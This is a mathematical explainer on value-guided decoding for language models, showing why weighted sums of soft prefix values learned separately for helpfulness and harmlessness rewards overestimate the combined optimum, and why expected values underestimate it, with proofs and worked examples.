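# Why prefix values learned separately for each reward do not add up to the optimum for the combined reward

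## What is a prefix value, and which optimum is it meant to reach?

A large language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a sampler draws one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. Value-guided decoding methods adjust these probabilities during generation without changing the model's weights. A second network, the value function, scores the text that each candidate token would lead to, and the decoder raises the probability of tokens with high scores. The value function can be much smaller than the language model. For example, *Q♯* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a value function with one billion parameters to steer a model with 70 billion.

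Suppose a developer has one frozen assistant and two reward models, one that scores finished responses for helpfulness and one that scores them for harmlessness. Each user sets the weights on the two scores with each request. Retraining the assistant for every setting would take far too much compute, so the developer trains a separate value function for each reward and, at each token, adds their outputs using the user's weights. *Merge and Guide* (2025) calls this weighted sum a standard approach, and *MAVIS* (Carleton, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) builds its decoder on it. Whether the sum is the right quantity depends on what each value function should compute, which follows from the optimum the decoder is meant to reach.

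### The objective and its solution over whole responses

Let x be the prompt, y a complete response, and π_ref(y|x) the probability that the frozen model gives to y. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to next moves, so the frozen model is the reference policy. The rewards are r_1 and r_2, and the user's weights w_1 and w_2 are non-negative and sum to 1. The combined reward is r_w = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2.

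Maximising reward alone would be a poor aim, because reward models are imperfect and a policy can find text that scores well and reads badly. The usual objective therefore charges a price for moving away from the reference policy:

J(π) = E_π[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The first term is the average reward of responses drawn from the steered policy π. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one distribution has moved from another:

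KL(π ‖ π_ref) = E_π[log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))]

To compute the KL divergence, one draws responses from the steered policy, divides each response's probability under that policy by its probability under the reference policy, and averages the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero only when the two policies agree, and infinite when the steered policy produces something that the reference policy never would. If the steered policy drops responses that make up half of the reference policy's probability and doubles the probability of the rest, the divergence is log 2, about 0.69. Multiplying by the KL weight β converts the divergence into units of reward. At β = 0.25 the penalty is about 0.17, so the change improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than that.

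This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference policy, the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The proof takes two lines. Solving the formula for the reward gives r = β log(π*/π_ref) + β log Z(x), and putting this into the objective gives

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π = π*. Any other decoder therefore falls short of the best attainable objective by exactly β times its divergence from π*.

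In plain words, the optimum keeps the reference policy's distribution and multiplies the probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. One extra unit of reward multiplies the odds of a response by exp(1/β), which is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 55 at β = 0.25. A response that the reference policy cannot produce stays at probability zero whatever its reward. Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt changes nothing, since Z(x) absorbs it. (Readers who go to the literature should check the notation. Zhou and colleagues write η for β, and some papers use a multiplier on the reward that corresponds to 1/β.)

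### From whole responses to next tokens

Sampling directly from this formula is infeasible because Z(x) sums over every possible response. According to *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander et al., 2025), the computation needed to convert such a distribution exactly into next-token probabilities scales as the vocabulary size raised to the power of the response length. The next-token probabilities still exist, and the chain rule of probability gives their form.

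Call the prompt together with the tokens generated so far the prefix s, and write sa for the prefix after token a is appended. Under the optimum, the probability of reaching s is the total probability of all responses that begin with s. Summing the solution above over those responses gives

π*(s) = π_ref(s) · E[exp(r/β) | s] / Z(x)

Here the expectation runs over the completions that the reference policy would write from s. The same formula holds for sa, and π_ref(sa) = π_ref(s) · π_ref(a|s). The probability of the next token is π*(sa) divided by π*(s), and in that ratio both Z(x) and π_ref(s) cancel:

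π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · E[exp(r/β) | sa] / E[exp(r/β) | s]

It is convenient to put the two expectations back on the scale of rewards. Define the soft prefix value

V(s) = β log E[exp(r/β) | s]

and the rule becomes

π*(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp((V(sa) − V(s))/β)

The term V(s) is the same for every candidate token, so it only normalises. V(sa), the value of the prefix that the token creates, distinguishes one token from another.

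The rule is exact. Multiplying it along a response of any length makes each intermediate value appear in the exponent once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so these values cancel. The two that remain are the value of the finished response, which is its reward, and the value of the bare prompt, which is β log Z(x). The product is therefore the whole-response solution.

Zhou and colleagues reach the same formula from reinforcement learning, where the soft Bellman equations compute values backwards from the last token:

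V(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(V(sa)/β)

For language, this recursion reduces to a single average over reference completions, because appending a token is deterministic and the only randomness is in the choice of token. Their derivation also lets us interpret the soft value V(s) as the highest reward, net of the KL penalty, that any policy could still achieve from s onwards, even though the formula for V(s) uses only text from the unsteered model.

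### Why a partial response needs a judgement about its endings

Scoring unfinished text requires a value function, not just the reward model, because a reply's helpfulness and harmlessness can depend on words not yet written. Suppose a user is locked out of a flat and the reply so far reads "The quickest way in is". It may go on to recommend a locksmith or to explain how to force a neighbour's window. Any sensible score for helpfulness or harmlessness at this point has to weigh the ways in which the sentence could end.

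Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove this as a theorem in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*. Developers commonly fit a reward model to pairs of complete responses, so that the response people preferred gets the higher score. The training loss never involves partial responses, so the fitted model may assign them any score. In the paper's extreme case, the model scores every prefix zero and gives the whole reward at the last token. This reward model is valid for finished text, but a decoder that relies on it reproduces the reference policy up to the final token.

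The effect also appears in practice, but not in every test. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares value functions with ARGS, which scores partial text with a whole-response reward model. On general instructions, the unsteered Qwen3-1.7B model had a mean score of 1.81. ARGS lowered it to −9.57, while the better of two value functions raised it to 5.53. On harmful requests, ARGS did help, raising the score from −6.47 to −3.51, but the value function raised it to 16.25. Each test used 100 prompts and a single reward model as judge. The value functions were also trained with a larger reward model than the one ARGS used, so the margins reflect both the difference in method and the difference in reward model.

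A value function is hard to learn for the same reason. Blondel and colleagues point out that the network receives only the text so far and must implicitly sum over all possible continuations.

### Expected, soft and combined values

There is more than one way to summarise the possible endings, and two of them are in common use. For a reward r_i, with all expectations over completions by the reference policy:

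- the expected prefix value is U_i(s) = E[r_i | s];
- the soft prefix value is V_i(s) = β log E[exp(r_i/β) | s];
- the combined soft value is V_w(s) = β log E[exp(r_w/β) | s].

The expected value U_i is the mean score the response will get under r_i if steering stops here. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) uses this value, confusingly written V*, to guide decoding, and proves it optimal for a next-token objective that the paper describes as more restrictive than the whole-response one. The derivation above requires V_i when r_i is the only reward, and V_w when the user wants the mixture.

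A prefix's soft value can be well above its expected value. If all of a prefix's completions score 0.5, both values are 0.5. If the completions instead score 1 or 0 with equal chance, the expected value is still 0.5, but with β = 0.25 the soft value is 0.25 × log(0.5 e⁴ + 0.5) = 0.83, because a steered decoder can favour the completions that score 1. The soft value is never below the expected value. It approaches the expected value as β grows and departures from the reference model are penalised more heavily, and it approaches the best reachable reward as β shrinks to zero.

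Both kinds of per-reward value can be estimated from the reference policy's completions, without training a steered policy. Mudgal and colleagues estimate U_i by sampling responses from the reference policy and fitting the value function, at every prefix, to the reward of the finished response. Minimizing squared error pulls the prediction towards the mean reward, which is U_i. The soft value V_i can be estimated from the average of exponentiated rewards. *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression* (2025) does this for a prompt, using several sampled responses. Zhou and colleagues learn the whole distribution of rewards that follows a prefix, from which they can compute the soft value for any β. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, that distribution is determined by a single number, the chance p of success, and V = β log(1 − p + p exp(1/β)).

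Soft values are harder to estimate because a few rare completions can dominate the average. If one completion in a thousand scores 1, the rest score 0, and β = 0.1, the soft value is 0.31. But about nine times in ten, a hundred samples include no completion that scores 1, so the estimate is zero.

V_w is an average over the same completions, so a developer can estimate it for weights fixed in advance. But V_w changes with the weights, and the user chooses those later. Separate value functions are appealing because the developer hopes to combine V_1 and V_2 into V_w on demand.

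### The product rule for whole responses

For complete responses that hope is fully justified. Let π_i* be the single-reward optimum, the solution of the objective for r_i alone, and π_w* the combined optimum, the solution for r_w. Because the weights sum to 1, the reference policy splits into powers along with the rewards:

π_w*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2)/β)

= (π_ref(y|x) exp(r_1/β))^w_1 × (π_ref(y|x) exp(r_2/β))^w_2

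∝ π_1*(y|x)^w_1 × π_2*(y|x)^w_2

The sign ∝ means "equal up to a constant factor that does not depend on y". The combined optimum is exactly the weighted product of the single-reward optima. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) derives a version for a wider family of divergence penalties, and *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid, 2026) states the rule in this form.

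In one example, the reference policy gives three responses equal probability, β = 0.25, and the two rewards have equal weight. Response A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B scores 0 and 1, and C scores 0.8 on both. The helpfulness optimum gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.68, 0.01 and 0.31. The harmlessness optimum gives 0.01, 0.68 and 0.31. Multiplying the square roots of each response's two probabilities and rescaling gives C the highest probability, although neither separate optimum does. The results are 0.19, 0.19 and 0.62, the same probabilities as optimizing the combined reward directly.

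The rule holds only if all the single-reward policies share one reference policy and one β, and each is the true optimum for its reward, which a trained network only approximates. If the weights do not sum to 1, the product also needs a factor of π_ref raised to the power of 1 minus the sum of the weights, as *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) shows.

A decoder cannot use the rule as it stands, for the old reason that the rescaling constant runs over all responses. The obvious remedy is to apply it one token at a time: multiply the specialists' next-token probabilities, each raised to its weight, and rescale over the vocabulary. Shi and colleagues and Hamidieh and colleagues both do this. Substituting the token-level formula for each π_i* shows what the resulting decoder computes:

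π_ref(a|s) exp((w_1 V_1(sa) + w_2 V_2(sa))/β), rescaled over a

So multiplying the single-reward optima token by token is the same as adding their soft values. The combined optimum uses V_w(sa) instead of the sum w_1 V_1(sa) + w_2 V_2(sa). The two are equal when sa is a finished response, because each value is then equal to its reward and the combined reward is defined as the weighted sum. They can differ while the response is unfinished. Hamidieh and colleagues caution that for prefixes the two distributions are "not generally identical", and Kurennoy and colleagues construct a case with four possible responses in which the token-by-token product gives one first token a probability of 5/8, while the whole-response product gives it 1/2. Training error can't be the cause, because both policies in that case are known exactly.

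## Why do soft values learned for separate rewards not add up?

### Rewards that only check for an attribute

The simplest case is a reward that depends only on whether the finished text has some attribute, such as formality. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) steers a frozen reference policy towards such an attribute using a classifier, which reads the text so far and estimates the probability that the completed text will have the attribute. The decoder multiplies each candidate token's probability by the classifier's estimate for the text with that token added, then rescales the results to sum to one. By Bayes' rule, perfect estimates would reproduce the reference policy's distribution over texts that have the attribute.

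In a limiting case of soft-value decoding, the reward r_i is 0 when a text has attribute i and −∞ when it does not. Then exp(r_i/β) is 1 or 0, and its average over completions of a prefix s is the probability p_i(s) that a completion has the attribute, so V_i(s) = β log p_i(s). The correct value for attributes 1 and 2 together is β log p_12(s), where p_12(s) is the probability that a completion has both. Adding the separate values gives β log(p_1(s) p_2(s)), which is correct only if the attributes are independent given the prefix.

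If each attribute has probability 0.5 after some prefix, the sum implies that a quarter of the completions have both. The true share could also be one half, if the same completions have both attributes, or zero, if no completion does. Two perfect classifiers each output 0.5 in all three cases, so training either one better cannot show which case holds.

Yang and Klein explicitly assume that the attributes whose log-probabilities they sum are "conditionally independent". In their poetry test, the model receives the first line of a Shakespeare couplet and must write a second line that is in iambic meter, rhymes with the first and ends a sentence. They train a predictor for each requirement, judge that the three should be "roughly independent", and add the outputs. The requirements are unlikely to be exactly independent, since a line whose last word rhymes with "fear" ends on a stressed syllable,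 as an iambic line does. The approximation was still close enough to be useful, as the steered model met all three requirements for 44% of 154 opening lines and the unsteered model met them for none. In a second test, the attributes are whether particular words appear later in the text, and Yang and Klein concede that independence "may be imperfect" in that case.

Adding the log-probabilities of two attributes gives each a weight of 1. If the weights add up to 1 instead, independence no longer makes the weighted sum equal the combined value. With weights of one half, the combined reward is still 0 for texts with both attributes and −∞ for all others, so V_w(s) is still β log p_12(s). But the weighted sum is now β log √(p_1(s) p_2(s)). If the attributes are independent and each has probability 0.5, this sum corresponds to a joint probability of 0.5, but the true one is 0.25. The weighted sum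 is never too low, because p_12 is at most the smaller of p_1 and p_2, which is at most their geometric mean.

### The weighted sum is never too low

The same inequality holds for any rewards. If the weights sum to 1, then at every prefix

V_w(s) ≤ Σ_i w_i V_i(s)

*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) proves this by induction for two equally weighted rewards. The two shorter proofs here start from the definitions and cover any weights that sum to 1.

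One proof uses the fact that V_i(s) is the highest reward, net of the KL penalty, that any policy can achieve from s onwards. Write J_i(π; s) for what a particular policy π achieves:

J_i(π; s) = E_π[r_i | s] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref | s)

Now take the weighted sum for a single policy. The rewards combine into r_w, and since the weights sum to 1, the penalty appears exactly once:

Σ_i w_i J_i(π; s) = E_π[r_w | s] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref | s) = J_w(π; s)

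The value V_w(s) is the maximum of this sum over all policies, with the same policy used for every term. In the sum of the w_i V_i(s), each term is maximised separately, so the policy can differ between terms. The maximum of a sum is at most the sum of the maxima, so V_w(s) is at most the sum of the w_i V_i(s).

The three responses from the previous section show this most simply if we ignore the KL penalty. A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, B scores the reverse, and C scores 0.8 on both. The highest score for each reward is 1, so with equal weights the separate maxima average 1. But the highest combined reward any single response achieves is 0.8, from C.

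The other proof works directly on the averages. Hölder's inequality states that for non-negative random quantities X_1 and X_2 and a weight w between 0 and 1,

E[X_1^w X_2^(1−w)] ≤ E[X_1]^w E[X_2]^(1−w)

At w = 1/2, this is the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. With X_i = exp(r_i/β) and the average taken over the reference policy's completions of s, the left side becomes E[exp(r_w/β) | s]. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β gives the result for two rewards, and Hölder's inequality for several factors extends it to more.

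Hölder's inequality also gives the condition under which the values do add. When both weights are positive, equality requires X_1 to be a constant multiple of X_2, so r_1 − r_2 must be the same for every completion that the reference policy could write from s. This condition applies to each prefix separately, so the values of two rewards that conflict badly across most prompts can still add exactly after a prefix that has settled everything either reward scores. Perfect correlation between the rewards is not enough to satisfy the condition. For example, if r_2 is always twice r_1 and the completions differ in score, the weighted sum is still too high.

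### Each value comes with its own continuation

The first proof shows that values add exactly as long as the same policy writes the rest of the response, so the error arises only when the values assume different policies. *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction* (Hunt, Barreto and colleagues, 2019) uses this property to evaluate an existing policy on a new mixture of rewards, and extends it to objectives that reward randomness as well as score. The extension works because each reward's value includes the full bonus for randomness, and weights that sum to 1 count that bonus once in total.

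Soft values learned for separate rewards assume different policies. V_1 is the value of the prefix if the policy optimal for helpfulness writes the rest, and V_2 is its value if the policy optimal for harmlessness does. In the half-finished reply to the locked-out user, the helpfulness policy may go on to explain how to force a window, and the harmlessness policy may recommend a locksmith. The weighted sum includes the usefulness of the first ending and the safety of the second, although the decoder can write only one of them. Hunt and colleagues call adding the values this way "compositional optimism" because it assumes that both optimal returns are achievable at once.

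Carleton and colleagues first train each value model on completions by the reference policy. In later rounds, each model learns from its own separate continuations, written by a decoder that the model's previous version steered. For one dialogue dataset and a 7-billion-parameter base model, they use four rounds for helpfulness, three for harmlessness and two for humour. Each round is meant to bring the value closer to the soft optimum for its reward, but it also moves the value further towards continuations that suit that reward alone. The decoder then adds these values using the user's weights, without a correction term.

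Separately learned soft values can be combined exactly for some combined rewards. Haarnoja and colleagues contrast the weighted sum with earlier work by Todorov, which combines rewards by a soft maximum. In the present notation, the combined reward is β log(w_1 exp(r_1/β) + w_2 exp(r_2/β)), which is high when a response does well on either reward. Its soft value is exactly β log(w_1 exp(V_1/β) + w_2 exp(V_2/β)), because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. A weighted sum of rewards instead favors responses that do well on both. Its exponential is a product, and the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages.

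### The gap measures disagreement between the single-reward optima

Call the error the additivity gap:

Δ(s) = Σ_i w_i V_i(s) − V_w(s)

For two rewards with weights w and 1 − w, it has an exact form, derived here from the definitions. Let y stand for a complete continuation of s. The single-reward optimum gives it the probability

π_i*(y|s) = π_ref(y|s) exp((r_i − V_i(s))/β)

Raise the first optimum to the power w and the second to the power 1 − w, multiply them, and sum over all continuations. The powers of π_ref recombine into π_ref, the rewards combine into r_w, and the two values come out of the sum as a constant:

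Σ_y π_1*(y|s)^w π_2*(y|s)^(1−w) = exp((V_w(s) − w V_1(s) − (1−w) V_2(s))/β) = exp(−Δ(s)/β)

The sum on the left measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no continuation in common. The Rényi divergence of order w, which *Relative Entropy via Distribution of Observables* (2022) sets out for orders between 0 and 1 and above 1, is the logarithm of this overlap divided by w − 1. Therefore

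Δ(s) = β(1−w) D_w(π_1* ‖ π_2*)

where the divergence compares the two optima over complete continuations of s.

In the three-response example, with β = 0.25 and w = 1/2, the two optima have an overlap of 0.49, so the gap is 0.25 × log(1/0.49), or 0.178. Computing the values directly gives the same gap, because V_1 and V_2 are both 0.821 and V_w is 0.643.

The identity implies the inequality, since Rényi divergence of these orders is never negative and is zero only for equal distributions. Listing the rewards in the other order makes no difference, even though the identity has a factor of 1 − w and no matching w, because (1−w) D_w(P ‖ Q) equals w D_(1−w)(Q ‖ P). *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2012) gives this property, called skew symmetry.

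A sum over complete continuations is as impractical here as it was for Z(x). It can be broken into tokens, though. Every continuation starts with some token a, and each optimum's probability for the continuation is its probability for a times its probability for whatever follows. Grouping the continuations by first token gives

exp(−Δ(s)/β) = Σ_a π_1*(a|s)^w π_2*(a|s)^(1−w) exp(−Δ(sa)/β)

with Δ = 0 once the response is finished. The gap at a prefix thus depends on disagreement over the next token and on the gaps that remain after it. Two optima that agree on the next word can still have a large gap if they part ways a sentence later.

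Hunt and colleagues prove this recursion in a more general setting, where actions may have random consequences and later rewards may count for less. They start from the weighted sum, repeatedly apply the soft Bellman equation for the combined reward, and track how far the result falls below the sum. Subtracting this shortfall from the weighted sum gives the exact combined value for any number of rewards whose weights sum to 1. They describe the shortfall as a discounted sum of Rényi divergences between the policies at each step. In language generation, where appending a token has only one possible result and rewards are not discounted, the shortfall reduces to the single divergence above. The recursion uses only the two optima, so a network could in principle learn it.

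### Multiplying the optima token by token

As the previous section showed, multiplying the single-reward optima token by token and rescaling gives the same decoder as adding their soft values. Both methods therefore make the same error, and training specialised language models instead of value functions doesn't avoid it.

The algebra behind this equivalence is older than its use in language models. Urain, Li and colleagues (2021) use it to control robot arms in *Composable Energy Policies for Reactive Motion Generation and Reinforcement Learning*. If each policy's probabilities are proportional to an exponential, a weighted product of the policies corresponds to a weighted sum of the exponents. This holds for any exponents, so it does not imply that the sum is the right exponent for a task with many steps. Shi and colleagues prove their optimality result for whole responses, then use greedy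 search to work token by token, which they describe as more efficient "without much performance loss".

The loss enters through the rescaling. Let B(s) be the overlap of the two next-token distributions:

B(s) = Σ_a π_1*(a|s)^w π_2*(a|s)^(1−w)

It equals 1 if the optima agree on the next token and is smaller if they do not. The whole-response product divides by one constant at the end, the same for every response. The token-by-token product divides by B(s) at every step, and B(s) depends on the text so far. Write q for the resulting decoder. Multiplying its token probabilities along a response y gives (again a derivation made here)

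q(y|x) = π_w*(y|x) · exp(−Δ(x)/β) / (B(s_1) B(s_2) ⋯ B(s_T))

where s_1 to s_T are the prefixes from which the T tokens of y were drawn. The exponential is the same for every response. The product of overlaps is not, and it is smallest for responses that pass through strong disagreement. Adding soft values therefore produces such responses too often, compared with the combined optimum.

### Haarnoja and colleagues' two bounds

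Haarnoja and colleagues bounded the same gap in 2018. They study policies trained for reward plus randomness, with two equally weighted rewards and β = 1, and average the two value functions. They prove in Lemma 1 that the combined value is at most this average and at least the average minus a correction, C*.

To compute C* for a language model, give each prefix the cost

d(s) = −β log B(s) = β(1−w) D_w(π_1*(·|s) ‖ π_2*(·|s))

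which is the divergence between next-token distributions only. After a candidate token, C* is the largest total cost that any continuation could collect. Haarnoja and colleagues compare it to the value of an adversarial policy that seeks out disagreement. The lemma thus guarantees that adding never overestimates by more than this worst case. (Their printed lemma omits a factor of one half that appears in the proof. It remains true, but it is twice as loose as it needs to be.)

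Unrolling the recursion gives a tighter limit. It shows that exp(−Δ(s)/β) is the average, over text written by q, of the product of the remaining overlaps. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

Δ(s) ≤ E_q[total of d over the remaining prefixes]

The worst case over continuations has become an average over text that the decoder would actually write.

Overestimated values do not necessarily lead to bad decisions, and Theorem 1 of the same paper bounds the loss in performance. The policy built from the averaged values falls short of the optimum by at most D*, the expected sum of C* over the steps that this policy takes. Disagreement therefore matters only if it occurs in continuations of prefixes that the decoder visits. But C* already totals the worst disagreement over all remaining steps, and D* sums these totals across steps, so it counts late disagreement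 many times. Haarnoja and colleagues call the bound "likely quite loose".

For language models the exact loss is available for comparison. The previous section showed that any decoder falls short of the best objective by β times its divergence from the combined optimum. Inserting the formula for q gives

loss = E_q[total of d over all prefixes] − Δ(x)

If responses are 200 tokens long and d is 0.01 at every prefix, the gap after the first token is 1.99, which equals the lemma's limit with the one half restored. The theorem's bound on the loss is about 197, but the actual loss is zero because every candidate token has the same gap and the rescaling removes any term that all candidates share. So a large gap does not by itself show that the decoder performs badly.

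The bounds do support Haarnoja and colleagues' qualitative conclusion that policies are better candidates for combination when they keep several options open. Such policies overlap more, whereas deterministic policies have infinite divergence unless they are identical.

### Scaling and dependence

The attribute example showed that independence makes full-weight sums exact but leaves an error in weighted averages. The reason is that the gap has two sources. To separate them, define the soft value of the already weighted reward,

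S_i(s) = β log E[exp(w_i r_i/β) | s]

and split the gap as follows. The split is a derivation made here.

Δ(s) = Σ_i [w_i V_i(s) − S_i(s)] + [Σ_i S_i(s) − V_w(s)]

The first bracket, the scaling part, arises because multiplying a soft value by a weight is not the same as multiplying the reward by that weight. The product w_i V_i is the soft value of w_i r_i at a KL weight of w_i β instead of β. At a weight of one half, the penalty for leaving the reference policy is therefore half as strong as it should be. A weaker penalty can never lower a soft value, so the scaling part is never negative when the weights lie between 0 and 1. It is zero when the weight is 0 or 1, or when the reward is constant over the completions. Yang and Klein describe a related problem with a single attribute. They write that multiplying a classifier's log-probability by a constant would change the strength of control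 but depart from the Bayesian derivation, and they leave it out of the poetry test.

The second bracket, the dependence part, compares the average of a product with the product of the averages. For two rewards, it is positive when exp(w_1 r_1/β) and exp(w_2 r_2/β) have a negative covariance over the completions, as is typical when rewards conflict, and negative when the covariance is positive. If the rewards are independent, it is zero, but the scaling part is unchanged.

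The table uses the scores from the three-response example, again with β = 0.25. In every row, each reward has the scores 1, 0.8 and 0 with equal probability, so V_1 and V_2 are both 0.821. Only the pairing of the two rewards' scores changes.

| How the two scores are paired | Scaling part, weights ½ and ½ | Dependence part, weights ½ and ½ | Gap, weights ½ and ½ | Gap, weights 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
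| In conflict (responses A, B and C) | 0.075 | 0.103 | 0.178 | 0.275 |
| Independent | 0.075 | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Identical | 0.075 | −0.075 | 0 | −0.129 |

With weights of one half, independent rewards still have a gap of 0.075. Identical rewards have no gap, because their dependence part exactly cancels the scaling part. When the weights sum to 1, the total gap cannot be negative, so the dependence part can at most cancel the scaling part.

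The last column shows that the guarantee fails when the weights sum to more than 1. With both weights equal to 1, there is no scaling part, and the gap has the same sign as the dependence part. For identical rewards, the sum is now too low. The proof by maxima explains the change. If the weights sum to W, the weighted sum of the J_i subtracts the KL penalty W times, while the combined objective subtracts it once. For W above 1, the extra penalty lowers the sum while the separate continuations raise it, and either effect may be larger. For W below 1, the sum subtracts too little penalty, so both effects raise it and the inequality still holds.

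If a developer strengthens the steering by raising all the weights but leaves the value functions unchanged, they therefore no longer know the direction of the error. Relearning the value functions with a KL weight of β/W restores the guarantee, because optimising W times a weighted average of the rewards with a KL weight of β is the same problem as optimising the average with a KL weight of β/W.

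## Expected values do add up, so why do they still miss the optimum?

Expected prefix values use the same reference-policy completions for every reward, so the order of weighting and averaging makes no difference:

U_w(s) = E[Σ_i w_i r_i | s] = Σ_i w_i E[r_i | s] = Σ_i w_i U_i(s)

Here U_w is the expected value of the combined reward. The equality is exact at every prefix, however strongly the rewards conflict, and for any weights, including negative weights and weights that do not sum to 1. In the three-response example, helpfulness and harmlessness each have a mean of 0.6, and so does their equally weighted combination.

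Training one expected-value function per reward and adding the outputs therefore gives the same function as training one on the combined reward, apart from training error. But the optimal decoder needs V_w, which differs from U_w.

### Steering one token and then stopping

Suppose a decoder uses U_w in place of V_w:

u(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) exp(U_w(sa)/β), rescaled over a

To find what this decoder optimises, fix a prefix s, let p be any distribution over the next token, and define the one-step gain

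G(p; s) = E_{a∼p}[U_w(sa)] − U_w(s) − β KL(p ‖ π_ref(·|s))

The first two terms give the change in expected reward if p chooses one token and the reference policy writes everything after it. The third charges for the change to that one token. The algebra that solved the whole-response objective applies again, with U_w(sa) as the reward and a single token as the response:

G(p; s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(U_w(sa)/β) − U_w(s) − β KL(p ‖ u(·|s))

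Only the last term depends on p, so the gain is largest when p = u. The decoder is optimal for a problem in which it may change the current token and must then stop steering. In practice, it solves the same problem again at the next prefix, still assuming that the current token is the last one it will change.

The whole-response objective is made of the same one-step gains. For any policy π,

J(π) = U_w(x) + E_π[Σ_t G(π(·|s_t); s_t)]

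where s_t runs over the prefixes of a response that π writes. (The intermediate expected values cancel in pairs, and the penalties for single tokens add up to the penalty for the response.) The choice of a token has two effects on this sum. It changes the gain at the present prefix, and it changes which prefixes come later. The decoder u maximises the first effect and ignores the second. The true optimum will accept a smaller gain now to reach a prefix from which later steering can gain more.

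The identity also implies that, with exact values, the decoder never does worse than the unsteered model on the whole-response objective. Leaving the reference policy's probabilities unchanged gives a gain of zero, so the largest gain at any prefix is at least zero, and therefore J(u) ≥ U_w(x).

### The combined soft value lies between the two sums

The exponential function is convex, so Jensen's inequality says that the average of exp(r_w/β) is at least the exponential of the average of r_w/β. Taking logarithms gives U_w(s) ≤ V_w(s). Together with the upper bound from the previous section,

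Σ_i w_i U_i(s) = U_w(s) ≤ V_w(s) ≤ Σ_i w_i V_i(s)

The lower bound holds for any weights, but the upper bound requires non-negative weights that sum to 1. In the three-response example with β = 0.25, the weighted sum of expected values is 0.600, V_w is 0.643, and the weighted sum of soft values is 0.821. The sum of expected values is much closer to V_w in this example, but that isn't always true. If a user puts all the weight on one reward, the sum of soft values equals V_w, while the expected value is still too low.

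The shortfall has an exact form. Under the combined optimum, a completion's probability is its reference probability times exp((r_w − V_w(s))/β). Averaging the logarithm of the ratio over reference completions gives

V_w(s) − U_w(s) = β KL(π_ref ‖ π_w*)

with both distributions taken over complete continuations of s. The additivity gap grows with the disagreement between the single-reward optima. This shortfall instead grows with the distance between the reference policy and the combined optimum, and it vanishes when the combined reward is the same for every completion. When the combined reward varies little compared with β, the shortfall is roughly its variance divided by 2β. That estimate gives 0.040 in the example, where the true figure is 0.043.

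### Prefixes whose good endings are rare

If the shortfall were equal for all candidate tokens, rescaling would remove it, but it is largest for prefixes that only occasionally lead to high rewards.

Suppose a prompt asks for a proof, and the first token commits the response either to a partial answer or to a full proof. The reference policy chooses each with probability 0.5. A partial answer always scores 0.5. A full proof scores 1 if a later token introduces the right lemma, which the reference policy does one time in five, and 0 otherwise. With β = 0.25:

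| First token leads to | Expected value | Soft value | Probability under u | Probability under the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.39 |
| Full proof | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.23 | 0.61 |

The expected value of 0.20 is based on the full proof failing four times in five, but the decoder would still be steering when it reached the lemma and would choose the right one 93% of the time. Because it relies on the lower figure, it turns away from a branch on which it would usually succeed. The whole-response objective is 0.35 for the reference policy, 0.49 for u and 0.56 for the optimum, so u obtains about two thirds of the available improvement.

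Stronger steering does not help. The full proof has the lower expected value, so any increase in strength moves more probability to the partial answer. In the limit, u always gives the partial answer and scores 0.5, although a response that scores 1 is available.

In a small tree constructed by Zhou and colleagues, the expected-value decoder settles on the branch with the lower reward as β approaches zero. If the reference policy rarely takes that branch, the decoder also ends up further from the reference policy than the optimum does. Carleton and colleagues say they retrain value models on steered text because of this kind of undervaluation. After retraining, the values no longer add up exactly, because each reward's values are based on its own continuations.

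### Two optimality claims for the same decoder

Mudgal and colleagues claim optimality only for their next-token objective, which is G divided by β. Besides regression on final rewards, they offer a second way to train the value function, which uses the identity

U(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) U(sa)

The network learns to match, at each prefix, the average of its own predictions one token later. This training works even on responses that another model wrote. The soft Bellman equation has the same structure but averages exponentials, so the plain average leads to U rather than V. Mudgal and colleagues measure divergence over whole responses in their experiments, and they note that this favours competing methods that optimise that divergence directly.

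One experiment added a value for length to a value for helpfulness and harmlessness, which a single reward model scored together. Steering by the helpfulness and harmlessness value alone made replies longer. Adding a negative reward for length kept replies at their original length but lowered the win rate on helpfulness and harmlessness. The decoder sampled several blocks of tokens from the reference policy and kept the block with the best combined value, rather than adjusting single tokens. The experiment shows that a developer can change the trade-off without retraining, but it did not measure how close the result is to the combined optimum.

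*Value Augmented Sampling for Language Model Alignment and Personalization* (Han, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2024) makes a stronger claim in Proposition 3.1, that u solves the whole-response problem of maximizing expected reward under a limit on KL divergence. The proof example is a counterexample, because the optimum at β = 0.25 chooses the full proof 61% of the time, while u chooses it at most half the time at any strength.

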